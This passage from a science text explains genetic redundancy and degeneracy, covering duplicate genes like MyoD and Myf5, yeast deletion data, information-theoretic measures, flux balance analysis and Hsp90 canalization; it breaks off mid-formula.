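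MyoD also has functions that Myf5 can't take over. *MyoD is required for myogenic stem cell function in adult skeletal muscle* describes mice without MyoD whose muscles regenerated very poorly after injury. When the mice also lacked dystrophin, the protein missing in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, their muscle disease was much worse and they died early. Even without injury, fewer MyoD mutants than expected survived to weaning when they shared a litter with healthier pups, though this loss did not occur in litters made up entirely of mutants. The overlap between the two genes also differs between species. *Evolution of Somite Compartmentalization* reports that zebrafish without MyoD die, because the gene is needed for head muscles and some of the fast fibers of the trunk.

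### Duplicates compared with single-copy genes

In 2003, Xun Gu and other geneticists tried to estimate how often duplicate genes explain a missing phenotype in yeast. Gu describes the analysis in *Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2023). They used growth measurements of deletion strains in five media, one rich in glucose and four that required the cells to respire. After excluding genes of unknown function, they had 1,147 genes with at least one paralogue and 1,275 without. They classed a deletion as having a "weak or no" effect if the strain grew at more than 95% of the pool's average rate in all five media.

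| Effect of the deletion | Duplicate genes | Single-copy genes |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| Moderate or strong | 23.3% | 31.5% |
| Weak or none | 64.3% | 39.5% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the duplicates explain. If they had behaved like single-copy genes, 39.5% of them would have had a weak effect or none when deleted. The actual share was 24.8 percentage points higher, an excess of about 285 genes, or 23% of all the genes in the sample with a weak effect or none. The published estimate was that duplicates account for at least a quarter of the deletions without a phenotype. On either estimate, most of these deletions need another explanation, and 39.5% of the single-copy genes had a weak effect or none without a paralogue to compensate for their loss.

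The calculation assumes that duplicates would have been as important as other genes without a second copy. But if evolution more readily keeps two copies of genes that were never very important, duplicates would look dispensable even if they never covered for each other.

Gu and his coauthors found further evidence that duplicate genes really do back each other up. Genes with a close paralogue were more often dispensable than genes with only a distant one. When the two copies differed in activity, deleting the more active one was more likely to have a severe effect. Deleting one copy also had a similar effect to deleting the other. The resulting fitness values differed by 0.193 on average across 418 pairs, far less than in random pairs. This last result is weaker evidence, because the two deletions would also have similar effects if both paralogues were necessary.

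Researchers have disagreed about whether sequence similarity predicts how well one duplicate can back up another. Andreas Wagner's earlier study of 45 yeast duplicates found no significant correlation, a result Gu attributes to the limited data. But *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness* cites later evidence that similarity and backup are not correlated. It also cites evidence that duplicates from the yeast genome doubling are less likely to be essential than single-copy genes, however far their sequences have diverged. Both results are possible if similarity is only a rough guide to shared function. The muscle proteins, for example, can replace each other in cultured cells although they resemble each other in only one region.

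*Global study of holistic morphological effectors in the budding yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae* compared 2,507 duplicate genes with 1,807 single-copy genes and found that cell shape was also more abnormal after deleting a single-copy gene than after deleting a duplicate. Gu reports that in worms, conserved genes with only one copy were about 2.6 times as likely to show an effect in the RNA interference survey as conserved genes with a duplicate. The true difference may be larger, since RNA interference aimed at one gene can also reduce the expression of a near-identical copy.

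*Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness* describes two studies that found, puzzlingly, that duplicate and single-copy mouse genes were about equally likely to be essential. One proposed explanation is that duplicated mouse genes tend to be those whose proteins interact with many others, so they were unusually important to begin with. Gu also argues that the mouse genes chosen for knockout were a biased sample that overstated the proportion of essential genes. Neither explanation rules out duplicates backing each other up, but both show that the comparison depends heavily on which genes it includes.

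*Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations* found that human genes with a 90% identical relative were about a third as likely to carry known disease mutations as genes with only remote relatives. Backup by the similar gene would explain this, but so might the difficulty of finding mutations in near-identical genes, because short DNA reads from them are easy to confuse.

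### Deleting both paralogues in human cells

Removing both genes is a more direct test. In 2020 Merve Dede and colleagues tested about 400 pairs of human paralogues in three cell lines, using a DNA-cutting enzyme that can disrupt two genes in one cell. They had noticed that half of the genes active in all cancer cell lines never show an effect in single-gene screens, and that paralogues are especially common among these. Disrupting both genes harmed the cells for 24 pairs that earlier single-gene screens had missed, and for 14 of these pairs it did so in all three lines.

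In 2021, Phoebe Parrish and colleagues screened more than 2,000 paralogues in two cell types. They found that 12% were synthetic lethal in at least one type, meaning that cells survived losing either gene of a pair but died when they lost both. These pairs included the genes for MEK1 and MEK2, two enzymes that relay growth signals.

These percentages may understate how often duplicates back each other up. A screen in cultured cells would miss a pair like MyoD and Myf5, which matter for building muscle but not for growth in a dish. It would also miss a function shared by three paralogues, since deleting two leaves the third. And every copy of both genes must be disrupted, usually four in a cell with paired chromosomes, so some cells will keep a working copy.

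### Why a perfect backup should disappear

Selection can't preserve both of two perfectly redundant genes, so one should eventually decay. If mutation breaks a given gene in one in a million copies per generation, a population of modest size should lose one of the two by chance within something like a million generations, which for mice is less than a million years. Mice and zebrafish both have MyoD and Myf5, so the pair has survived since the two species' last common ancestor, more than 400 million years ago. *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast* compared the growth of single and double deletions, including 257 duplicate pairs in which neither gene is essential, and concluded that substantial redundancy can last about 100 million years.

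Martin Nowak and colleagues showed in 1997, with a mathematical model, that redundancy can nevertheless be stable. A haploid organism that reshuffles its genes by mating is enough to show the reasoning. Suppose that either A or B is sufficient, that losing both is lethal, and that mutation breaks A at rate u and B at rate v per generation. Imagine that working copies of B are rare. Individuals with a broken A then nearly always die, so broken copies of A make up only about a fraction u of the population, the share that mutation newly creates each generation. A working B saves these individuals and makes no difference to anyone else, so its average advantage is about u. Mutation meanwhile destroys copies of B at rate v. B therefore spreads if

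u > v

and disappears if u < v. The same argument applies to A when A is rare, with u and v exchanged. If the genes do the job equally well, the one that mutates faster is lost, and if the rates are also equal, neither has an advantage and chance eventually removes one. Both genes stay only if something else favors the one that would have been lost.

*A works better and breaks more often.* Suppose individuals that rely on B alone have a fitness lower by s. Selection then keeps A, and it keeps B if u(1 − s) > v. The 2003 yeast result fits the idea that A works better, since one copy is often more active and its loss more severe. But the poorer copy must also break less often, and it is hard to see why it usually would. The advantage of keeping B is also tiny. By Kimura's formula, if the net advantage is one in a million in a population of 100,000, a broken B is still about 90% as likely to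 take over as it would be if B were useless. A very large population could preserve the pair this way, but yeast cells seldom mate with unrelated cells, which weakens the argument for yeast.

*The backup has another function.* If B also does something that A can't do, most mutations that break B harm the organism immediately, and selection removes them. Only mutations that destroy the shared function but spare the other one can erode the backup. These should be much rarer than mutations that break the whole gene, so u can easily exceed their rate. MyoD and Myf5 appear to fit, since they cover for each other but each is also needed separately, MyoD for muscle repair and Myf5 for the early start of muscle formation. *Feature Identification of Compensatory Gene Pairs without Sequence Homology in Yeast* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2012) also cites evidence that most backup genes with several functions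 cover only one of their partner's functions.

*A sometimes fails although the gene is intact.* An embryo might by chance make too little of A's protein when it needs it. If this happens in a fraction d of individuals, B gives an advantage of about d, and selection maintains B if d is greater than the mutation rate v. An error in one embryo in ten thousand would be a hundred times the assumed mutation rate. Errors this rare are plausible but hard to measure. *Overlapping functions of the myogenic bHLH genes MRF4 and MyoD* suggests that muscle genes need a threshold amount of the whole family of factors, which several genes normally reach together. If so, an embryo missing one of those genes would fall below the threshold more often. The poor survival of MyoD mutants in mixed litters is consistent with this, although it could have other causes.

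The last two conditions have the best support in muscle, but under both of them the backup is imperfect, because losing one gene does some harm outside the standard test. Gu similarly suggests that a loss that looks harmless might reduce fitness by 1%, and argues that such a loss would rarely spread through a population with an effective size above 100. That threshold is too low, because at a size of 100 Kimura's formula still gives the broken gene about 31% of the chance of spreading that it would have if it did no harm. At 1,000 the chance is negligible. A 1% loss of fitness would therefore be enough to explain most surviving pairs.

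Redundancy might also be common even if it does not last, because genomes keep producing new duplicates, and at any time some pairs are too young to have decayed. Gu mentions this possibility. It would not explain why particular pairs have lasted 100 million years. Gu also suggests that overlap may remain as a by-product when two copies stop diverging because each has become part of a different network. Tautz and colleagues still consider it unclear how backups survive if natural populations do not regularly need them.

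### Duplicates that become active when their partner is lost

In 2005 Ran Kafri and colleagues proposed that many yeast paralogues act as backups by becoming more active when their partner is lost, rather than by being active all the time. They measured how closely the activity of two paralogues rose and fell together across many conditions. According to Peng and colleagues, Kafri's group found that backup was most common when the average correlation was low, between 0 and about 0.2, but varied greatly between sets of conditions. Such genes behave differently most of the time but can be switched on together, whereas one would expect the best backups to be active at the same time. The best backups also shared some, but not all, of the control sequences that determine when a gene is active.

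This would help with the evolutionary problem, because a gene that is usually active at other times probably has its own job. It also requires the cell to detect the loss. One way is for one gene to repress the other, as MyoD seems to do to Myf5. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, give a clear example from mice. The ribosomal protein RPL22 normally inhibits its paralogue *Rpl22l1*. Without RPL22, the paralogue becomes more active, and the mouse makes proteins normally. They also describe three mouse genes for cyclin D, a protein that drives cell division. Deleting two of them raises the activity of the third, and the mutants have defects only in tissues where that increase doesn't happen. This comes close to the experiment missing for MyoD, because it links the increase to the absence of a defect.

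The examples show that the mechanism exists but not that it is common. Xionglei He and Jianzhi Zhang reanalyzed the yeast data in 2006 and concluded that a confounding variable explained Kafri's pattern. They found that the number of other proteins a gene's protein interacts with was correlated both with how similarly paralogues were active and with how dispensable they were. They found little evidence that reprogramming was widespread. Peng and colleagues cite other work in which such compensation was rare among pairs of genes that cells could not survive losing together, and a study in which a yeast gene's response to the loss of its duplicate depended on the environment. So an increase in a paralogue's activity is only a reason to test whether the increase matters in that mutant. The damaged gene or its messenger RNA can also trigger an increase whether or not the protein's function is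 lost, a process called transcriptional adaptation.

### Telling full redundancy from partial overlap

Researchers often call two genes redundant when knocking out either one alone produces no phenotype but knocking out both produces a severe one. Full redundancy and partial overlap can both produce this result, and they differ mainly in the results of further tests.

| Relation between A and B | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both |
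|---|---|---|---|
| Full redundancy | No effect in any condition | No effect in any condition | Shared function fails |
| Partial overlap | Defects where B is inactive or not sufficient | Defects where A is inactive or not sufficient | Shared function fails, and the separate defects appear too |
| One-way backup | No effect | Defect where A does not cover for B | Shared function fails |
| Independent functions | A's own defect | B's own defect | Roughly what the single deletions predict |

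The most informative tests for partial overlap are those where the two genes differ in when, where or how strongly they are active. The MyoD mutant was abnormal only after muscle injury, and the Myf5 mutant only in the early embryo. A researcher who had examined only uninjured adult muscle would have called both genes fully redundant.

The amount of gene product also matters. If the function needs a certain total amount from both genes, a mouse with one working copy out of the four may be abnormal, while each single knockout, which keeps two, is healthy. If one working copy is enough, that mouse will look normal too. Another test is to put the coding part of one gene under the control of the other. If the mouse is then normal in every test that the original knockout failed, the two proteins are interchangeable for those functions, and the genes differ in when and where they are active. If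 a defect remains, the proteins have diverged, or the swap has disturbed a neighboring gene, as the first Myf5 knockouts did.

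## Degeneracy, or different structures doing the same job

Two parts can do the same job without having originated as copies of each other. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, used the word degeneracy for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same output. The word does not imply decay, and biologists had long applied it to the genetic code, in which three-letter DNA sequences called codons specify a protein's amino acids. Because 61 codons specify 20 amino acids, most amino acids have several codons, and leucine has six. A mutation that turns one leucine codon into another leaves the protein unchanged.

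Edelman and Gally also used antibodies as an example. The body makes an enormous variety of these proteins, and several with different binding sites can attach to the same foreign molecule, so losing one kind seldom leaves the body defenseless. They put gene knockouts without a phenotype in the same class because they thought different gene products supply the missing function. Their list had 22 entries and included human communication, according to *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a review of the immune system.

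Degeneracy differs from redundancy, in which the parts are the same. *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1999) distinguishes the two by context, since elements with different structures may produce different outputs when circumstances change. Sails and oars can both move a boat, but oars still work when there is no wind, and a spare sail does not. The genetic code is also degenerate, and *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) cites evidence that stress can "lift" this degeneracy in bacteria. When the cells run short of an amino acid, codons that used to be equivalent yield different amounts of protein.

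### Does selection need degeneracy, or produce it?

Edelman and Gally claimed that degeneracy is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable outcome of it. They considered it necessary because selection needs inherited differences between individuals. If only one structure could do each job, nearly every mutation would break something, and selection could do little except remove the broken versions. If several structures can do a job, individuals may differ genetically and still function, and some of those hidden differences will matter when conditions change.

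This shows that degeneracy helps selection, but does not show that selection needs it. A single useful mutation can spread through a population of otherwise identical organisms. Identical spare copies of a gene also let mutations accumulate without harm, which is how many duplicated genes are thought to have acquired new functions.

Some evidence supports a weaker claim. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, describes simulations comparing systems of redundant proteins with systems of degenerate ones, with the same total of protein functions in each. Both kinds of system tolerated mutations, but mutations could produce many new phenotypes in the degenerate systems and few in the redundant ones. Whitacre concluded that degeneracy may be a precondition of evolvability, the capacity to generate heritable variation on which selection can act. However, the model was abstract, and selection can operate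 for a while in a population with very little evolvability.

The argument that degeneracy is inevitable is better. Selection acts on how well an organism survives and reproduces, whatever structure is responsible, so different structures that work equally well can persist. Engineers usually give each component one predetermined job and add identical spares. Edelman and Gally noticed that planned systems lack components with several overlapping functions, and evolution has no planner to remove such components.

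If exact spares tend to disappear, the overlapping pairs that last should mostly be degenerate. But two parts can also keep specializing until neither covers for the other, and selection prevents this only if the overlap itself brings some benefit. So we should expect some degeneracy in any evolved organism, though we don't know how much. Whitacre, summarizing the literature, calls its total contribution to biological robustness unknown.

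### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

Tononi and colleagues wanted to measure the two properties in a network. They used mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty, or entropy, is written H and measured in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a set of elements S and an output O is

MI(S; O) = H(S) + H(O) − H(S, O)

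where H(S, O) is the entropy of the two taken together. If S and O are unrelated, the mutual information is zero. If S is a coin toss and O always copies it, the mutual information is 1 bit.

Mutual information has no direction, so a high value does not show that the elements influence the output. Tononi and colleagues therefore assumed a system with no initial variation, injected random, uncorrelated noise into a subset of elements, and computed the mutual information between that subset and the output. They repeated this for every subset. The superscript P in the formulas marks a value obtained under this perturbation.

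Call the whole system X, let it have n elements, and write X_j^k for the j-th subset that contains k of them. Redundancy is then

R(X; O) = Σ_j MI^P(X_j^1; O) − MI^P(X; O)

This adds up what each element conveys when perturbed alone and subtracts what all of them convey when perturbed together. Any excess counts as overlap. Degeneracy is

D(X; O) = Σ_k [⟨MI^P(X_j^k; O)⟩ − (k/n) MI^P(X; O)]

where k runs from 1 to n and the angle brackets mean the average over all subsets of size k. If every element made its own separate contribution, half of the elements would convey half of the total on average, and every bracket would be zero. Degeneracy adds up how far subsets of each size exceed that straight line.

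In a simple example, two elements, A and B, are each on or off, and the output is on if at least one of them is on. Both rest in the off state. Perturbing A means setting it on or off at random, with equal probability, while B stays off. The output then always matches A, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Perturbing B alone also gives 1 bit. When both are perturbed, the output is on in three of the four equally likely cases, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The two elements fully determine the output, so their joint mutual information with it is also 0.81 bits. Redundancy is therefore 1 + 1 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits, and degeneracy is 1 − 0.81/2 = 0.59 bits.

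With only two elements, degeneracy always equals half of redundancy, because the bracketed term for k = 2 is zero and the one for k = 1 is half of R. The formulas therefore can't distinguish a redundant pair from a degenerate pair, although geneticists usually study pairs.

The example also depends on the resting state:

| Output is on when | Resting state | A alone | B alone | Both | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
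| A or B is on | Both off | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| A or B is on | Both on | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.41 |
| A and B are both on | Both on | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| Each has an output of its own | Either | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The second row corresponds to a knockout experiment. Both parts work, and turning off either one changes nothing. A geneticist would call this pair redundant, but its redundancy score is negative. The pair in the third row, where the output needs both parts, has the same positive score as the pair in the first. The formulas measure whether elements can influence the same output when perturbed from rest, not whether the output stays the same after one of them is lost. The resting state doesn't affect the result in a system whose influences simply add up, but it can for genes and proteins, which often have thresholds.

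Larger systems are needed to separate the two properties. Suppose that four elements each convey one unit of information when perturbed alone:

| System | Any 1 | Any 2 | Any 3 | All 4 | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Degenerate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the degenerate system, any two elements make separate contributions, but together they already convey everything the output can register, so the other two add nothing. The redundant system has the higher R and the degenerate system the higher D. The gap in D is small here but grows with size. With ten elements, a fully redundant system scores 4.5, and a degenerate one in which any five elements exhaust the output scores 12.5. This agrees with what Tononi and colleagues found in simulated neural systems. Degeneracy was low when each element affected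 the output independently or when many elements affected it only in the same way, and high when elements could do both. The formula does not give redundant systems zero degeneracy, so theirs is low only by comparison.

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a work on the control of movement, rewrites degeneracy in terms of redundancy at each scale. The algebra gives

D(X; O) = Σ_k [(k/n) R(X; O) − ⟨R(X_j^k; O)⟩]

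so degeneracy is high when the whole system has a lot of overlap and small groups within it have little. In the table, any two elements of the redundant system already overlap completely, while two elements of the degenerate system do not overlap at all. The same work warns that a redundancy of zero doesn't prove independence. Overlap adds to the score and cooperation between elements subtracts from it, so the two may cancel.

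### Problems with the measures

Kocaoglu and Alexander applied the degeneracy formula to random networks of ten on-off nodes, a common model of genes regulating one another, with five randomly chosen nodes as the output. When they cut connections, measured degeneracy went up, even though a network with fewer connections should be less able to reroute its work. This was probably because a node without connections never changes, and the formula cannot distinguish an output that stays constant because the network protects it from one that stays constant because nothing reaches it. When the researchers made every node occasionally flip at random, cutting connections reduced degeneracy as expected.

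Some individual networks still had negative values. Kocaoglu and Alexander suspected that the measure works poorly when a system, like a real cell, varies even without being perturbed. They could not say what a negative value would mean biologically.

Network size is a more serious obstacle. Estimating the entropy of a set of nodes requires observing the network long enough to see its possible states. A network of 100 on-off nodes has about 10^30 states, and in the researchers' trial with 100 nodes, the estimates stopped rising once they perturbed more than about 20 nodes. Nobody could compute the measure this way for all 6,000 yeast genes.

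The result also depends on what counts as the output. In a neural model, the output may be a fixed set of cells that drive muscles. *Systematic Measures of Biological Networks, Part II* (2016) extends degeneracy to biological networks described by differential equations, and lets the output set vary because such networks have no fixed one. Neither formula has a term for structure, so two identical neurons wired to different targets can raise the degeneracy score, and two unrelated enzymes with exactly the same effect on the output count as redundant. The measures formalize the idea that parts share one effect and differ in others, but someone has to examine the parts to determine whether they are structurally different.

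### Diverged paralogues and alternative routes

MyoD and Myf5 are hard to classify as redundant or degenerate. Researchers call them redundant, but the proteins have diverged and each gene has tasks of its own, so the pair also fits Edelman and Gally's definition of degeneracy. Whitacre gives a similar family, the yeast adhesins, as an example of degeneracy. These proteins, which let cells stick to things, normally have distinct roles but can perform one another's when the cell makes more or less of them than usual.

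Duplicated genes diverge gradually, so any cutoff in sequence similarity for calling them "structurally different" would be arbitrary. It matters more whether losing one gene ever has different effects from losing the other. When it does, as with MyoD and Myf5, whether the pair is called partly redundant or degenerate is mostly a matter of habit.

Metabolic routes are in one way a clearer example of degeneracy, because the enzymes involved often don't resemble each other. Whitacre calls the breakdown of glucose a classic example. Glycolysis splits the sugar and yields energy directly. The pentose phosphate pathway takes the sugar through other steps and makes NADPH, which cells use to build fats and neutralize harmful oxidants. Whitacre writes that the two routes can substitute for each other if necessary, although their total effects are not identical.

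How well one pathway can replace another depends on the organism. The bacterium *E. coli* can still grow on glucose, though slowly, after losing an early enzyme of glycolysis, because it sends the sugar through the pentose phosphate pathway. Baker's yeast also has this pathway, but without the same enzyme it cannot grow on glucose alone, probably because the pathway makes more NADPH than the cell can use. To establish degeneracy, researchers therefore have to remove one pathway and test whether the other is enough, because a map of pathways cannot show whether it is.

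*A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* describes how cells can also make ATP, their main energy carrier, in more than one way. Glycolysis can supply it without oxygen and leaves by-products such as lactate, or alcohol in yeast. Respiration in the mitochondria gets far more ATP out of each sugar molecule and leaves carbon dioxide. A yeast mutant that can't respire can't grow on glycerol, but it can live on glucose by fermenting it, though it grows more slowly. Respiration can't simply replace glycolysis on glucose, because it depends on glycolysis to prepare the sugar.

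### What counts as different, and what counts as the same

One objection to the concept of degeneracy is that almost any two parts differ in structure when examined closely, and almost any two functions are the same when described loosely. Humans have three genes for calmodulin, a protein that responds to calcium. The genes differ in their DNA but encode exactly the same protein, so they are different structures doing one job at the level of DNA and identical copies at the level of protein. Whether two parts share a function also depends on the description. Glycolysis and respiration share a function if it is described as "supplying energy", but not if it is described as "supplying energy without oxygen".

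Kelso (2012), in *Multistability and metastability*, wrote that degeneracy holds "at every conceivable level of description". If so, finding it in a particular case is no surprise and explains little. A claim of degeneracy becomes testable when the author specifies the level and the output. One such claim is that MyoD and Myf5 can each activate muscle genes in an embryo. Another, that yeast growing on glucose can bypass glycolysis, turned out to be false.

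The word also covers two different processes. In the philosophical paper *Robustness and Modularity*, Boone uses a car engine to distinguish redundancy from reorganization. If the carburetor fails and a spare takes over, the rest of the engine works as before. If the spark plugs fail and the engine turns itself into a diesel, making diesel fuel from its gasoline, it keeps running only because many other relationships inside it have changed. In what Boone calls "something of a terminological morass", authors often use degeneracy to mean something like reorganization, although the standard definition, different components performing the same function, is closer to simple substitution.

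Kocaoglu and Alexander's paper uses "degeneracy" in both senses. It first applies the word to the ability of different components to carry out the same or similar functions, then adds that degeneracy implies a change in the components' roles, so that one takes over a job it did not do before. It also lists rival names, including distributed robustness and functional redundancy. *Networked buffering* notes that others have called the same thing "partial redundancy", and treats degeneracy as the raw material of buffering across a whole network. In neuroscience, *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) redefines both terms for a theory in which brains update beliefs about the world.

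The word degeneracy does not distinguish between another structure substituting for the deleted one and the organism reorganizing after the deletion. The difference matters when interpreting a knockout, because substitution is evidence about the wild type, while reorganization may be evidence only about the mutant. In the cases above, mice without Myf5 turned on MyoD at the usual time, which looks like substitution, whereas *E. coli* without the glycolytic enzyme has to push far more sugar than usual through its other pathway.

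### Looking for a degenerate pair

Removing one member of a degenerate pair should cause a visible defect in some contexts but not in others. Baker's yeast without the first enzyme of the pentose phosphate pathway grows about normally on rich medium, because unrelated enzymes also make NADPH. The same mutant is unusually sensitive to hydrogen peroxide, which raises the demand for NADPH.

Degeneracy is easier to investigate than an unexplained null result because the structural difference between the parts suggests where a defect might appear. A researcher can look for differences in what else the parts produce, when they are active or what they need to work, and then test the mutant where those differences matter. This search fails if the parts are truly identical because, according to *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, redundant elements fail together under perturbation while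 degenerate ones diverge.

Finding a defect in one context is not enough to establish degeneracy, though. A gene with no backup and a single job, needed only under stress, would give the same pattern. In a degenerate pair, the gene also contributes in the context where deleting it did nothing, and deleting its partner as well would reveal that contribution. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* points to the corresponding pattern in brains, where damage to two areas can cause a larger deficit than the sum of the deficits from damaging each alone.

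Deleting a single gene reveals only the functions it doesn't share with other parts of the cell, so single deletions also tend to bias how genes are named and described. A researcher who found the yeast mutant in a hydrogen peroxide screen would naturally list the gene under resistance to oxidants. That would be correct, but it would omit that the enzyme also makes NADPH in unstressed cells, which no single deletion on rich medium would reveal.

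## Buffering spread across a network

A cell can also survive losing an enzyme when no other enzyme takes over its reaction, because many other reactions change speed and together make up for the loss. Biologists understand this network buffering best in metabolism, where they know most of the reactions and can calculate how the others would have to adjust when one stops.

The flux through a reaction is the amount of material it converts in a given time. If a deletion stops one reaction, the substance it consumed builds up, and the flux through other reactions that consume that substance usually rises. The material may then reach the same products by another route. But the new route may yield less, or produce something the cell can't use, so whether the mutant grows depends on the rest of the network.

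### Predicting growth after a deletion

Researchers predict the outcome with a method called flux balance analysis. They list the reactions, the gene behind each one, and how much of each substance every reaction uses and makes. They then look for a set of fluxes in which the cell makes each internal substance exactly as fast as it uses it up and no flux exceeds its limit, such as the fastest rate at which the cell can take in sugar. Many sets usually qualify, so researchers also choose an objective, normally the fastest possible growth. They represent growth as an extra reaction that consumes the ingredients of a new cell in fixed proportions. To simulate a deletion, they set the flux through the missing enzyme to zero and look for the fastest growth again. They don't need to know how quickly each enzyme works, which nobody has measured for most enzymes in living cells.

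The two routes for breaking down glucose make a small example. Glycolysis turns one glucose into two molecules of pyruvate, a raw material for much of the cell. The pentose phosphate pathway turns three glucose into five pyruvate, because it loses some carbon as carbon dioxide, and it makes six NADPH along the way. Suppose that a cell can take in 10 units of glucose an hour, and that one unit of growth uses 19 pyruvate and 6 NADPH. These requirements are invented, but the yields of the two routes are real. Let g be the glucose that goes through glycolysis, p the glucose that goes through the pentose phosphate pathway, and w the NADPH that the cell burns off because it has no use for it. The calculation makes growth as large as possible, subject to

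g + p ≤ 10

2g + (5/3)p = 19 × growth

2p = 6 × growth + w

The wild type does best with 7 units through glycolysis and 3 through the other pathway. Now delete the early enzyme that sends sugar into glycolysis, so that g = 0. The result depends on how much NADPH the mutant can burn off:

| Cell | g | p | w | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild type | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutant, no limit on w | 0 | 10 | 14.7 | 0.88 |
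| Mutant, w at most 5 | 0 | 3.4 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Mutant, w = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same deletion can be nearly harmless, harmful or lethal, even though all three mutants have the same alternative pathway. *E. coli* without this enzyme resembles the third row, and baker's yeast without it resembles the last.

If we delete the pentose phosphate pathway instead, the equations in the example predict no growth, because nothing else in them makes NADPH. Real yeast survives this deletion because it has other sources of NADPH, which the example leaves out. The method also assumes that a mutant reaches the best arrangement of fluxes available to it. A newly made mutant may not, so the calculated growth is an upper limit.

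Papp, Pal and Hurst, in *Metabolic network analysis of the causes and evolution of enzyme dispensability* (2004), used a model of this kind that covered the known metabolism of yeast. It correctly predicted the effect of deletion for 88% of the genes they studied. That is only a little better than predicting that every gene is dispensable, since about 80% of yeast genes are non-essential in the laboratory.

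### Small changes and alternative paths

A chain of reactions can absorb a partial loss even if there is no other route. Suppose that ten enzymes work one after another. In the simplest model, which Kacser and Burns published in 1981, the flux through the chain is proportional to

1 / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/e₁₀)

where e₁ to e₁₀ are the activities of the enzymes. If all ten activities are 1, the sum is 10. Halving one of them raises the sum to 11, so the flux falls by only 9%. Removing an enzyme completely stops the flux. This helps explain why an organism with one working copy of a gene so often looks normal, and why a knockdown can have no visible effect when a knockout would be lethal. It can't explain a complete knockout without a phenotype, which needs either another route or a condition in which the cell doesn't need the product.

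*A Network Model for the Correlation between Epistasis and Genomic Complexity* (Sanjuán and Nebot, 2008) describes a simulated network of two separate pathways with five nodes each. Its performance was the share of pathways that still produced an output, so knocking out any node halved it. Adding one connection, from the second node of the first pathway to the third node of the second, made two of the ten knockouts silent, because material could bypass the first two nodes of the second pathway. Duplicating a node, by contrast, protects only against the loss of that node. Real cells gain less from an extra connection than this simulation suggests, because the simulated first pathway can supply both outputs without running short.

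Wagner and Wright (2007), in *Alternative routes and mutational robustness in complex regulatory networks*, examined two large gene regulation networks and 15 networks that carry signals inside cells. They found that several different paths usually led from a regulator to its target. As with metabolic pathways, a map of these paths doesn't show whether any one of them is enough on its own.

In yeast, deleting a hub, a protein that interacts with many others, is lethal more often than deleting a less connected protein. *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* (Schrum and Gil, 2012) describes two possible explanations. Losing a hub may disrupt so many pathways that the cell can't compensate. Or a protein with many partners may be more likely to take part in at least one interaction that the cell can't live without. The second explanation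 doesn't require buffering.

### Canalization and Hsp90

The idea that organisms buffer genetic differences is much older than gene deletion. In 1942 the British biologist Conrad Waddington pointed out that wild animals and plants of one species look more alike than most mutants do, even though they differ genetically and grow in different conditions. He called this canalization. Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside with several valleys, each leading to a different outcome, such as one type of cell. *Canalization and Control in Automata Networks* explains that, in this picture, a mutation or a change in the environment matters only if it pushes the ball over a ridge into another valley. The picture does not explain why some outcomes are stable.

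If something buffers genetic differences, weakening it should make their effects visible. Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported such a case in fruit flies in 1998. They studied Hsp90, a chaperone, meaning a protein that helps other proteins hold their working shape. Many of those proteins carry signals during development. Some flies with one damaged copy of the Hsp90 gene had deformed wings, eyes, legs or other parts, and the type of deformity depended on the strain. Flies treated with a drug that blocks Hsp90 also developed abnormally, so the deformities were unlikely to come from another mutation on the same chromosome as the damaged gene.

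Rutherford and Lindquist then bred from the deformed flies. Within a few generations the deformities became common, and they kept appearing in flies with normal Hsp90, so the damaged gene had not produced them by itself. The flies already carried variants of several other genes, which had little visible effect until Hsp90 was weak or selective breeding brought enough of them together in one fly.

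Hsp90 probably allows slightly faulty versions of many proteins to work well enough. It can't replace the proteins it helps, so it is not a backup in the way that one muscle gene is for another. Some of the variation may also have been new. Valeria Specchia and colleagues reported in 2010 that flies with too little Hsp90 acquire mutations when mobile pieces of DNA insert themselves into genes.

Rutherford and Lindquist called Hsp90 a "capacitor" for evolution because it stores variation and releases it under stress. As *Channelling Evolution* (Niven, 2004) explains, heat can overload Hsp90, so hidden variants would be exposed to natural selection when conditions change. This doesn't show that Hsp90 evolved for that purpose, since its everyday job of stabilizing proteins would have the same effect. It still matters for interpreting null results, because a mutation that has no effect in a healthy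 strain may have one in a strain whose buffering is weak.

### Simulated networks that became robust

Waddington thought canalization evolved because natural selection favored individuals close to the best form for their environment, so anything that kept their offspring close to that form despite mutations would spread. *Waddington's canalization revisited* (Siegal and Bergman, 2002) tested whether robustness could evolve without selection for a particular form.

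They simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off. Each gene has an activity between −1 (off) and +1 (on). A table of numbers w_ij gives the effect of gene j on gene i, positive if it activates the gene and negative if it represses it. At each step, the activity of gene i becomes

s_i(t+1) = f(Σ_j w_ij s_j(t)), where f(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−ax)) − 1

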